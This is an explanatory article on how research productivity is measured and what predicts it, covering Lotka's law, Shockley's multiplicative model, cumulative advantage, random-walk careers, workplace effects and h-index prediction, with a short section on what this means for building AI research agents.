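# What predicts research productivity, and whether it can guide building AI research agents

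## What is research productivity, and how is it measured?

Research productivity is how much research a person, group or system produces in a given time or with given resources. Scholars measure it by counting papers or citations (mentions of a paper in later papers), or by measuring results. The study of research productivity dates from 1926, when Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in an index of the chemistry literature and found that a small fraction of them had written most of the papers. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and physicists have since asked whether ability, persistence, choice of problems, breadth or working conditions set the most prolific researchers apart. Universities and funders rely on productivity measures when they hire and promote people and award grants. In the 2020s, language models began to carry out research with little human help, and their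 builders also want to know what makes some of these systems better at it than others.

### The measures and their faults

In economics, productivity is output divided by input. *How do you define and measure research productivity?* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2014) applies that definition to research, where the output is new knowledge and the inputs include salaries, instruments and what the researchers already know. New knowledge cannot be measured directly, so every practical measure uses a countable proxy.

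The simplest measure of productivity is the number of papers a scientist publishes. A typical scientist in 2015 was an author of about 2.5 papers a year, according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, while the mathematician Paul Erdős published 1,475 in his lifetime. This measure gives a minor note the same weight as a landmark paper. Scientists can raise their count by splitting one study into several papers, and laboratory technicians in some fields can be named on hundreds of papers based on other people's ideas. Papers are also hard to match to their authors, because many scientists share a name and some change theirs.

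Joint papers also require a choice between full counting, which credits every co-author with a whole paper, and fractional counting, which splits the credit equally among them. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024) uses both methods, each with and without weighting papers by journal prestige, which gives four measures of the same careers. The counting method can greatly change a ranking. When *A critical review of the proposed reforms of the academic performance indicators* (2021) ranked Hungarian earth scientists both ways, the number of social geographers in the top quarter rose from 22 under full counting to 58 under fractional counting. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) acknowledges that equal shares can badly misstate one person's contribution to a single paper. It still favours them for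 many purposes, because such errors tend to cancel out over many papers and full counting also weights all co-authors equally.

Citations are a rough proxy for a paper's value. People also cite work to attack it or because a friend wrote it, and a new paper has no citations yet, however good it is. The two main subscription citation databases also under-represent the social sciences and humanities and over-represent English-language journals, according to Waltman's (2015) *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*.

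The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines paper and citation counts in one number. A scientist has index *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each and the rest have no more than *h*. Someone with 100 papers, of which ten have at least ten citations, scores 10. Once a paper has passed the threshold, further citations to it do not raise the score, and every co-author gets full credit for each paper.

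That last fault has grown with the size of research teams. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields and compared their ranking by h-index with their ranking by scientific awards. In physics the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation) fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. Over roughly the same years, the average number of co-authors on these physicists' papers rose from 121 to 952. Across all four fields in 2019, the correlation was 0.32 for a version of the index that divides citations among co-authors, against 0.16 for the ordinary one. The decline in the ordinary index's correlation remained after Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, so giant collaborations do not fully explain it.

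That comparison used awards as the standard, but 75.6% of the 4,000 researchers had won none of the awards on the list, so awards cannot rank most scientists, even most very prominent ones. Expert ratings come closer to what people mean by good research, because someone has read the work. But they are slow and expensive, and raters who know an author's reputation may judge the reputation instead of the work.

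The choice of measure can change which of two scientists appears more productive. In a hypothetical example, Vera publishes ten papers in five years, each with four co-authors and ten citations. Over the same five years, Tom publishes two papers alone, with 60 and 20 citations, and two with one co-author each, with 30 and 10 citations.

| Measure | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, full counting | 10 | 4 |
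| Papers, fractional counting | 2 | 3 |
| Citations | 100 | 120 |
| Citations divided among co-authors | 20 | 100 |
| h-index | 10 | 4 |

Vera is well ahead on papers and on the h-index, Tom on everything else. Abramo and D'Angelo's own formula tries to settle such cases by putting value, shared credit and cost together:

$$FSS = \frac{1}{w\,t}\left(f_1\,\frac{c_1}{\bar{c}_1} + f_2\,\frac{c_2}{\bar{c}_2} + \dots + f_N\,\frac{c_N}{\bar{c}_N}\right)$$

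Here *w* is the researcher's yearly salary, *t* is the number of years worked, and *N* is the number of papers. For each paper, *c* is the number of citations it received, *c̄* is the average number of citations for cited papers from the same year and subject, and *f* is the researcher's share of the credit. If both scientists earn one unit a year and the average is ten citations, Vera scores 0.4 and Tom scores 2.0. If Tom's salary were doubled, his score would fall to 1.0.

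This formula can give very different results from a plain paper count. When Abramo and D'Angelo ranked Italian universities by both, the rankings mostly agreed in medicine, with a correlation of 0.903. In physics the correlation was 0.426, and one university ranked 41st by the formula but 7th by papers per researcher. The formula is the better measure of productivity in the economist's sense, but it has all the weaknesses of citations as a measure, and it assumes that colleagues in a field have similar equipment and similar hours for research.

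Raw publication counts can't be used to compare researchers in different fields. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that the average member of a US doctoral department published 1.2 papers in history and 10.5 in chemistry over five years. Five papers would therefore be about four times the average in history but less than half the average in chemistry. Historians write books, which take longer. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which *US News and World Report* overlooked in 2017 when it ranked the world's computer science departments by journal papers. The field's own association called the result "nonsense". The h-index also varies by field. In *Inequality in measuring scholarly success*, Light, Gullickson and Harrison (2025) found averages of 19.8 in the humanities and 52.2 in medicine among highly cited US scholars, with about a third of all the variation lying between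 disciplines. They advise caution with any such number and would put the judgement of experts in the discipline first.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers study these differences using several kinds of evidence. Surveys and interviews can cover things that databases don't record, such as how a scientist picks a problem or spends a morning, but people misremember, and successful scientists may credit the wrong habit. Career records give less personal detail but cover many more scientists. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* compiles the publication histories of nearly all science laureates of the past century from CVs, university websites, Wikipedia and a citation database.

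Some studies test people in childhood and follow their later careers. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, gave the SAT, a US college admission test, to children of about 12 and has followed the high scorers ever since. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, report that 24% of a group in the top 1% of ability earned doctorates, as did 44% of a group in the top 0.01%, compared with roughly 2% of Americans in general. Because the children took the test first, their later careers cannot have affected their scores, though a favourable home could have improved both.

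Natural experiments give better evidence about causes. Something outside the scientists' control, such as a funding cut-off that falls between two nearly equal applicants, changes conditions for some scientists but not others, and researchers compare what follows. In a randomised trial, researchers make the change themselves and choose at random who receives it, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Trials give the strongest evidence for causal claims, but they suit small, short interventions, and nobody can randomly assign a person's childhood or doctoral supervisor.

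### Why a correlation among scientists can mislead

Most of the evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from people who already have jobs in science. A toy example shows how such evidence can mislead. Nine candidates apply to a laboratory, one for each combination of ability (1, 2 or 3) and persistence (1, 2 or 3). A candidate's output is the sum of the two, so ability and persistence are equally strong causes of output. The laboratory hires the six candidates whose sum is at least 4.

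Ability and output correlate at 0.71 among all nine candidates, but at only 0.50 among the six who were hired. This weakening is called range restriction. When a study covers only people already selected for a trait, the trait varies less and its correlation with anything else shrinks. Selection also creates a correlation between the two causes of output, ability and persistence. They are unrelated among the candidates but correlate at −0.50 among those hired, because anyone weak in one needed the other to get in. Someone who looked only at the hired group might wrongly conclude that ability makes people less persistent.

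Graduate admissions produce the same pattern. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) points out that a student admitted with a low test score probably has some other strength that made up for it. Scores on the GRE, a US graduate admission test, then look useless among admitted students. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) cites a psychology programme that ignored GRE scores in admissions. In that programme, the scores predicted performance in statistics and research methods courses well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.70. Basketball is a starker case. Height is useful in the sport, but Kell and Wai mention that among professional players it has almost no correlation with performance, and sometimes a negative one.

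In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, and reported that early performance correlates negatively with peak performance at the highest levels. The geneticist Michel Nivard replied that early and peak performance correlate positively in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the sign (quoted in *Selektions bias*, a 2025 post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne). One of the review's figures fits his view. Only 18% of international-level junior athletes reached that level as seniors, but that is a far better chance than an ordinary young athlete has.

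How much of the negative correlation is due to selection is a separate question. In the toy case, selecting on output weakened the link between ability and output but did not turn it negative. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, which combines simulations with long-run data from chess and athletics, finds that selection alone can reverse a correlation, and that such reversals depend heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite. The negative correlation may therefore accurately describe people at the top, but it is poor evidence that a slow start helps anyone get there.

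A related problem is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from people who stayed in science while ignoring those who left. Chess has unusually good records of both groups. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the international federation's database, which at first held only master-level players, with the German federation's, which covers all its members from novices up. Each had about 120,000 players. In the international records, players appear to start out strong and improve slowly, while the German records show beginners improving steeply. Studies of the international database regularly found differences between men and women in how skill develops, but researchers with full national records found that participation and dropout rates could account for them. The international database couldn't be used to check this because it left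 out players who quit before reaching the required level. A list of professors similarly leaves out people who quit research before becoming professors.

### AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. The model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, supplies the knowledge and the reasoning. Around it sits the scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for searching. A run typically goes like this:

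1. The scaffold hands the model a task, some background papers and perhaps the results of earlier attempts.
2. The model proposes an idea, or several, and the scaffold's search procedure settles which to try.
3. The model writes code for an experiment, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output or the error message.
4. The model interprets the result and either revises the idea, drops it or writes it up.

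AI research systems differ in how they divide the work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, used six agents, each for a stage of the scientific workflow. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, extend the sequence to peer review, revision and publicity, and warn that early errors grow as later stages build on them. For instance, code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, and the agent then interprets a result that doesn't test its idea.

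Paper counts are not a useful measure of productivity for AI research agents. FARS, a system described by Kong and colleagues, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At that pace it would match Erdős's lifetime total in about 140 days, but nobody would consider it his equal as a researcher. Developers therefore prefer scores on set tasks, such as how far an agent improves a small model within a fixed computing budget. These scores are quick to obtain and easy to compare, but a method that scores well can still work poorly in practice. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique*, an essay on automating AI research, argues that the only final measure of a new technique is whether other people use it or build on it.

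A good agent differs from a busy one largely in research taste, which is skill at judging which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. One reader commenting on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggested measuring this skill by asking models to propose ablations for a paper. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributed.

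Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some of this work can be scored clearly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has set agents to reduce failures such as deception, and measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each method closes. If a model is honest in 60% of tests and a method raises that to 80%, the method has closed half the gap. Other alignment work, such as deciding whether those tests capture deception at all, has no such score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats automating this field as an especially important use of AI labour, and one that can fail in several ways.

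Builders of research agents have to decide how many ideas an agent should try, how long it should stay with a failing one, how widely it should read and when it should stop. Scientists face the same choices, and a century of studies records which habits went with success. Unlike the people who did those studies, builders can give a habit to one copy of an agent, withhold it from another and compare the results. The human findings can suggest which habits are worth the computing time, provided that whatever made them work in people has some counterpart in agents.

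## Why do a few scientists produce so much more than the rest?

Lotka's 1926 study produced a formula for how unequal scientists' output is. The number of authors with *n* papers is roughly the number with one paper divided by a power of *n*:

$$A_n = \frac{A_1}{n^{a}}$$

Here *A*₁ is the number of authors with one paper, and the exponent *a* sets how steeply the numbers fall. Black, in *Lotka's law*, an entry in an online dictionary of algorithms, puts the exponent at nearly 2 in many cases. If it is exactly 2 and 1,000 authors have one paper each, the counts look like this:

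| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 3 | 111 | 333 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

If nobody had more than 100 papers, the full table would hold about 1,635 authors and 5,187 papers. Only 95 authors, or 6%, would have ten papers or more, but they would have written 45% of the papers.

Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, estimated the power-law exponent at 2.021 for physics and 1.888 for chemistry. He based the chemistry figure on the first 30 points of his curve, which left out the most prolific authors. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) criticise that choice and his fitting of a straight line to logarithms, a method statisticians now consider unreliable. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, used the full chemistry data, in which the top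 author had 346 papers. He got a better fit with a slightly lower exponent and an extra factor of e^(−0.0173*n*), where *n* is the number of papers. That factor reduces the predicted number of authors by 8% at five papers and 82% at 100, so the most prolific chemists were rarer than a pure power law predicts. He also warns that with nearly 7,000 authors, even a small difference between two curves gives an impressive test result.

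The formula describes the inequality without explaining it. Lotka counted only senior authors, and only over ten years, so a chemist who published a first paper in the final year looks the same as one who published once in the whole decade. Researchers who published nothing are missing from his data.

### Shockley's eight abilities

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, studied the staff of large laboratories in government, industry and universities, including people with no papers. At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men published a total of 258 papers in four years, but more than a third of the men published none.

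Shockley found that output roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of output follows the familiar bell curve. Most people are then at the low end and a few are very far above the average. A bell curve tends to appear when many independent quantities add up. A lognormal curve tends to appear when they multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Shockley therefore looked for things that might multiply, and suggested that a scientist must clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes*, a blog post by an ecologist, lists the abilities he had in mind:

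1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper to a journal
8. persisting with the changes the journal asks for

If a scientist's output is proportional to the product of all eight abilities, small advantages compound. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every step produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, compared with 1.5 times for someone who is 50% better at only one step. A very low score on any one ability sharply reduces output, however high the other scores are. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes* points out that two of the last four abilities concern getting a paper through a journal, which few academics would name first if asked what makes a great scientist.

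Shockley also concluded that a manager who wants the most papers for the money should hire the few most productive researchers, because the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50% to 100% more than the average but produce ten times as much. This assumes that the high output is due to the researchers themselves and would continue at a new employer.

Shockley inferred the eight abilities from the shape of the curve rather than measuring them in anyone. A shorter list also fits the curve. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, Zener (1968) multiplied three factors, each equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum. The average of each factor is half its maximum, so the average product is one eighth of the highest possible product. At Los Alamos the average was 1.6 papers per man over four years, which puts the maximum at about 13. With that value, the three-factor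 curve closely matched the data. Eight factors of this kind would put the maximum at 256 times the average, or about 410 papers.

Eight abilities could still produce Shockley's data if people differed much less on each of them than Zener assumed, so nobody can tell from the curve how many abilities matter without first measuring how much each one varies. Zener thought his three were curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, which he had been recommending to students for years, but he didn't measure them.

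The worked example also requires someone who is above average on all eight abilities. If the abilities are independent and half of all scientists are above average on each, only one scientist in 256 meets that requirement. If the abilities tend to occur together, such people are more common, but the eight may then partly reflect one underlying trait. The model also assumes that each scientist works alone. Several readers of the blog post objected that a poor writer with good ideas can find a co-author who writes well.

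### Cumulative advantage

Scientific output can also become very unequal among people of equal talent. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have being given more. Well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and that credit helps them get money, students and attention for their next project. This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely.

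A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Two equally able scientists start with one paper each. Each new paper goes to one of them at random, with a probability equal to that scientist's share of the papers so far. After ten more papers, every split from 11–1 to 1–11 is equally likely, so the chance that one scientist has at least three times as many papers as the other is 6 in 11, or 55%. If a fair coin decided who got each new paper, the chance would be 11%.

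In the 1970s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed this idea as the probability theory underlying Lotka's law. His paper *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* derives a distribution that includes the inverse-square law as a limiting case. Feedback can therefore produce the same curve that Shockley explained with eight abilities. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that lognormal and power-law curves are often too similar to tell apart in real data, so it would be hard to choose between the explanations by looking at the curve more closely.

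If advantage is cumulative, scientists' output should grow more unequal as they age. Paul Allison and John Stewart tested this in 1974 with survey data on American chemists, physicists, mathematicians and biologists, and found that output was more unequal among those further into their careers. But they compared older and younger scientists at one point in time, so the groups also differed in when they trained and in who had already left. Inequality could also grow because less interested scientists gradually turn to teaching or administration.

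Better evidence comes from a Dutch grant programme for early-career researchers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants whose review scores fell just above the funding cut-off with those just below. The two groups were nearly identical on paper. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. This is strong evidence that winning one grant helps a scientist win more funding later. But a winner with twice the funds need not publish twice as much, so the funding gap doesn't measure the difference in research output.

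### The random-walk model

A few scientists may produce far more than the rest even without feedback from success. *Scientific productivity as a random walk* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2023) modelled the careers of 2,085 computer scientists at universities in the US and Canada. In the model, a scientist's first-year output is drawn at random. Each year after that, output rises or falls by a random amount, but never below zero. The typical size of the change depends on career stage, and the same rules apply to every scientist.

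A toy example shows how this makes scientists' output unequal. Eight identical scientists each publish two papers in their first year. In each of the next three years, their output rises or falls by one paper with equal probability, except that a scientist at zero stays there instead of falling. Each scientist gets a different one of the eight possible sequences of rises and falls, so their four-year totals are 14, 12, 10, 8, 8, 6, 4 and 3. The top two have written 40% of the papers, though all eight are equally able. Early luck matters most because a rise or fall in one year carries over into the years that follow.

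In the full model, simulated totals after 21 years follow a lognormal distribution, which Shockley had explained by differences between people. The model also explains why yearly output, averaged over many scientists, rises quickly and then slowly declines, even though only about 20% of individual careers follow that pattern. The researchers found that yearly changes in output become smaller after the early career. Because output can't fall below zero, large random changes push the average up, and it drifts back down when the changes shrink. The model therefore reproduces the average curve without any decline in a typical scientist's ability. The researchers also fitted the model to 22,952 academics in 12 fields, and in every field except history the yearly changes became smaller in the last career stage.

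By the fifth year, the real group contains more very productive scientists than the simulated one, and real scientists' output varies less from year to year. Years without papers are also more common in real careers, at 15% against 9% in the simulations. Some scientists therefore stay productive, and others stay inactive, more than they would if their output changed only by chance.

Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues suggest that research groups explain some of this steadiness, since students and postdocs usually stay for more than a year. Lasting differences in ability or drive would produce the same pattern. The steps are also only loosely "random", since they include failed experiments, new collaborations and the birth of children, some of which depend on the person. The model proves that a lognormal curve is not evidence of unequal talent, but scientists may still differ in talent.

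### Department, team and colleagues

Group size is one of several working conditions that could keep a scientist productive. Prestigious universities offer many of these conditions together, and their researchers publish slightly more. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* compared researchers in six scientific and technical fields over the first 15 years of their careers. Those at elite institutions averaged 21.8 papers, 8.5% more than the average of 20.1 elsewhere. The gap in citations was much larger, at 494 against 305.

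Elite universities might make people more productive or might hire people who already are, and hiring records alone can't settle which. Top-ranked universities train up to six times as many future professors as lower-ranked ones. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows that, when competition is intense, a gap this large can arise without a huge difference in talent or an unfair market. For example, suppose that output follows a bell curve at two universities and that employers hire only people three standard deviations above the average of the weaker one. If the stronger university's average is moderately higher, by 0.6 standard deviations, 0.82% of its graduates qualify, about six times the 0.13% who qualify from the other.

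Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate the two explanations in computer science. They used matched pairs to distinguish the effect of training at a prestigious department from that of working at one. Where people worked predicted their later output and citations, and where they had trained did not explain the difference. They also considered whether prestigious departments select better people, expect more of them or keep only the productive ones. In a summary published by Lehigh University, Way said they found "only weak evidence for each". However, matching can only account for recorded differences, and a hiring committee may have seen promise that a publication list did not show.

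If the workplace does raise output, the most likely reason is that it gives scientists more people to work with. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) combined employment, publication and federal survey data on 78,802 academics at 262 American universities. Prestigious universities had more funded graduate students and postdocs, so their professors ran larger groups, and larger groups published more. Individual members of these groups were no more productive than their counterparts elsewhere.

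The same researchers also compared academics who moved, as *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes. They matched 778 mid-career academics in pairs, in which one person moved to a place with more available labour and the other to a place with less. This comparison also pointed to labour as the reason for the higher output. Similarly, *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that authors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon published about as much as authors elsewhere, except for the top 1%, whose extra output came from having more co-authors.

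Economists define productivity as output divided by input. By that measure, a professor with 15 assistants who publishes three times as many papers as a colleague with five is no more productive. But the number of assistants a professor has depends only partly on the workplace. Professors usually pay students and postdocs from grants, and a better scientist may win more grants.

A much larger study of movers found little benefit from prestige itself. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 American academics who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. They projected each person's output from the trend before the move and compared it with actual output afterward. On average, actual output was within about 3% of the projection, and it never differed by more than about 5%. People who moved to more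 prestigious universities showed no lasting gain in papers or citations. The difference in output between movers and similar colleagues who had stayed in the same department was also close to zero. The only consistent change was that the share of collaborators who were new rose by about two percentage points.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Way and colleagues. A first job may shape a career more than a later move does, although the assistant professors in Yan and Ni's data made no lasting gains either. The studies may also have measured different things. A more prestigious university doesn't always provide a bigger group, whereas Zhang, Wapman and colleagues chose their pairs by the change in available labour. Yan and Ni's trend method could also hide some gains. If a young academic's output was climbing steeply but would have levelled off without the move, the method would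 count continued growth as no effect. The matched comparison makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Together, these studies give stronger evidence for an effect of staff than for an effect of reputation.

Where scientists work may matter more for the quality of their output than for the quantity. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that academics trained abroad publish 1.13 more papers a year than those trained in the US, and 0.89 more when the comparison is limited to people at the same university, in the same field and at the same rank. Academics trained abroad also publish 0.09 more papers a year that rank among the top 1% by citations, but that gap almost disappears in the same comparison. The link between workplace and quality may be partly circular, because universities hire and promote people for having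 written highly cited papers.

Survey evidence from Europe suggests a larger role for personal traits. *The European research elite* (2025) examined what predicts whether an academic is a top producer in 11 countries. Characteristics of the institution explained little. The paper interprets this as support for the "sacred spark" theory, which holds that some scientists have an inner drive to do research wherever they work. That conclusion goes further than the data, because a survey can miss the conditions that matter most, such as how many good students a professor has, and their effects could be mistaken for inner drive.

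Colleagues are another part of the environment. *The Higher-Ed Organizational-Scholar Tension* cites research in which departments with a star researcher had higher output overall, but this may partly be because good scientists choose to work near each other. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang avoided this problem in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or unusually young, for reasons unrelated to the research. Their surviving co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was concentrated among people who worked on similar ideas, and sharing a building mattered less.

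So a star does raise collaborators' output, but 5% to 8% is tiny compared with the differences Lotka and Shockley recorded. A star can also hold other people back. In later work with Christian Fons-Rosen, Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, former collaborators published less in the star's field while outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited.

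### Output with equal resources

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates how much scientists' output would differ if they all had the same money, time and staff. It uses survey answers rather than paper counts. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties.

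The reasoning is that inputs are worth more to people who can do more with them. Suppose that a professor produces *α* units of knowledge from each unit of input and values each unit of knowledge at *p*. The professor should then pay up to *pα* for one more unit of input. Someone who would pay twice as much as a colleague, and values knowledge equally, must expect to produce twice as much with it. The full model has two inputs, funding and research time:

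$$\text{output} = \alpha \times \text{funding}^{\gamma} \times \text{time}^{1-\gamma}$$

Here *α* is a person's productivity and *γ* measures how heavily their research depends on money. *γ* is high in chemistry and low in the social sciences. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 of salary to do one hour less of administration.

The estimated differences in *α* are large. Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after adjusting for other differences between professors, the ratio is about 29. The same ratio for manufacturing firms is usually between 1.5 and 5. Professors with higher estimates also had more publications and citations, which suggests that the estimates reflect real differences in productivity.

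But these estimates rest on professors' beliefs, inferred from hypothetical choices. The method overstates the productivity of overconfident professors and understates that of modest ones. It also counts any input the survey missed, such as excellent students or a well-equipped laboratory, as productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. They also can't tell how much of *α* is fixed capability and how much a scientist acquired through cumulative advantage.

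Bertolotti and colleagues also used their survey to test for cumulative advantage, by checking whether professors with more grants and publications have more resources than their estimated productivity justifies. They do, but a typical step up in past success is associated with extra resources of only about 5% to 10% of the average. This is much smaller than the doubling of funds in the Dutch study. The two results are compatible if an early grant makes scientists more productive, because the survey method would then count that benefit as part of *α*.

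### How much of the inequality is due to the person?

Bertolotti and colleagues provide the most direct estimate. They attribute 46% of the variation in output (on a logarithmic scale) to differences in productivity, and the rest to differences in funding, time and the kind of research. The figure rises to 80% when they leave out the overlap between productivity and the other factors. They say this is because more productive researchers obtain more suitable resources. But by their formula, that overlap should raise productivity's share, and could lower it only if more productive researchers had fewer resources. Until someone resolves this, 46% is a rough figure at best.

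A deeper problem with any such percentage is that when two causes multiply, there is no correct way to divide their joint effect between them. Suppose Ann has twice Ben's ability and three times his staff, and the two multiply, so she produces six papers for each of his. Ben would produce two papers with Ann's ability and his own staff, or three with her staff and his own ability. Ability alone would close one paper of the five-paper gap, and staff alone would close two. The other two papers appear only when Ben has both.

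How much of the group's output is due to Ann also depends on how she got her staff. If funders gave her a large group because they recognised her ability, some of the output is due to her. If she narrowly won her first grant and the next three followed from it, much less is. Most studies can't distinguish these cases. Steady success over a career wouldn't show which is true, because staff and grants persist along with talent.

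Fixed talent can't explain the whole gap, because the Dutch grants and the deaths of star scientists show that circumstances change what scientists receive and produce. Some of the inequality does last, since the random-walk model, which leaves out all lasting differences, predicts too few consistently productive scientists. But part of that lasting inequality could come from a large group or a steady grant. If the 46% figure is right and is an upper bound, as the researchers believe, less than half of the variation comes from what scientists would bring to a new job with equal resources. The share due to abilities they had before their careers began is smaller still, and nobody has measured it.

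## Does a scientist's past work predict the next, and does more work mean better work?

Scientists who publish more than their colleagues early in their careers usually still do so decades later. In *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, Kwiek and Szymula (2025) followed 320,564 scientists in the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. They divided each career into early (years 5 to 14 of publishing), middle (years 15 to 24) and late stages. At each stage, they ranked scientists within their discipline by their total papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals, and split each ranking into ten equal groups.

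| Move between groups | Early to middle career | Middle to late career |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth to top tenth | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| Bottom tenth to bottom tenth | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Top tenth to bottom tenth | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Bottom tenth to top tenth | 0.5% | 1.4% |

If output at one stage were unrelated to output at the next, every figure in the table would be about 10%. Only 162 of the 32,063 scientists in the bottom tenth early in their careers had reached the top tenth by mid-career. Of the scientists in the top tenth at mid-career, 84% had started in the top three tenths and 2% in the bottom three.

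But nearly half of the top group dropped out of it at each step. Kwiek stressed this in Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026), and warned that publication indicators work much worse for individuals than for large groups. Smaller studies found effects of roughly the same size. Kwiek and Roszka (2023), in *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, found that about half of the most productive fifth of Polish scientists stayed in that fifth after each promotion. They also cite an Italian study in which 55% of top scientists stayed at the top for two four-year periods and 35% for three.

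The large study includes only scientists who kept publishing. According to earlier work by Kwiek and Szymula, about a third of new authors stop publishing within four years and about half within a decade. A star who quit after 12 years is missing from the table, even though a prediction that she would stay productive would have been wrong. The table therefore probably overstates how reliably a strong start leads to a strong career. Weak starters who quit are missing too, and since they never rose, late risers are an even smaller share of all beginners than of those who kept publishing.

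Lasting talent would produce this stability, but so would cumulative advantage or a large research group. The ranking also mostly reflects how much scientists publish, so it is weak evidence of how good their next paper will be.

### Predicting the h-index

In 2012 Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording published a formula for predicting a scientist's future h-index, which counts both papers and citations. It has five inputs:

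1. the current h-index
2. the square root of the number of papers
3. the number of years since the first paper
4. the number of different journals the scientist has published in
5. the number of papers in top journals

Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) presents a prediction method built and tested on 3,293 scientists, nearly all of them neuroscientists, and intended for scientists at the assistant professor level.

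Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, tested the formula on other careers. For prominent physicists and biologists, it explained about 75% of the variation in h-index 15 years ahead. They then showed that this figure would be high even if past work did not predict future work, because an h-index can never fall and so a scientist's future h-index includes the present one.

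Suppose that everyone's h-index rises each year by a random amount with variance *σ*², unrelated to the rises in other years. After *t* years the variance of the h-index is *tσ*². After a further *d* years it is (*t* + *d*)*σ*², and the two values share the first *t* years of rises. The share of variation that the present value explains is then

$$R^2 = \frac{t}{t+d}$$

For scientists ten years into their careers, the present h-index would explain 10/15, or 67%, of the variation in h-index five years later, even though by construction nothing in the first ten years helps to predict what happens in the next five. The equation also shows why such predictions look better for older scientists, who have a larger *t*.

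Penner and colleagues confirmed this by building artificial careers from yearly h-index increases drawn at random from the real data. The h-index looked even more predictable in these random careers than in the real ones. When they used the formula to predict only the *increase* in a scientist's h-index, it did much worse, especially for young researchers.

Even the increase includes new citations to old papers, whereas an employer wants to know about papers the candidate hasn't written yet. Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, found that future citations to existing papers were easy to predict, but citations to future papers were hardly predictable. Penner and colleagues compared separate five-year periods, counting only papers and citations from within each period, and did find a low but real correlation among established scientists. Acuna replied, in Nature's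 *Divinations of academic success may be flawed*, that his formula still predicts better than the current h-index alone, which is what people were already using. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the formula can predict the impact of future papers.

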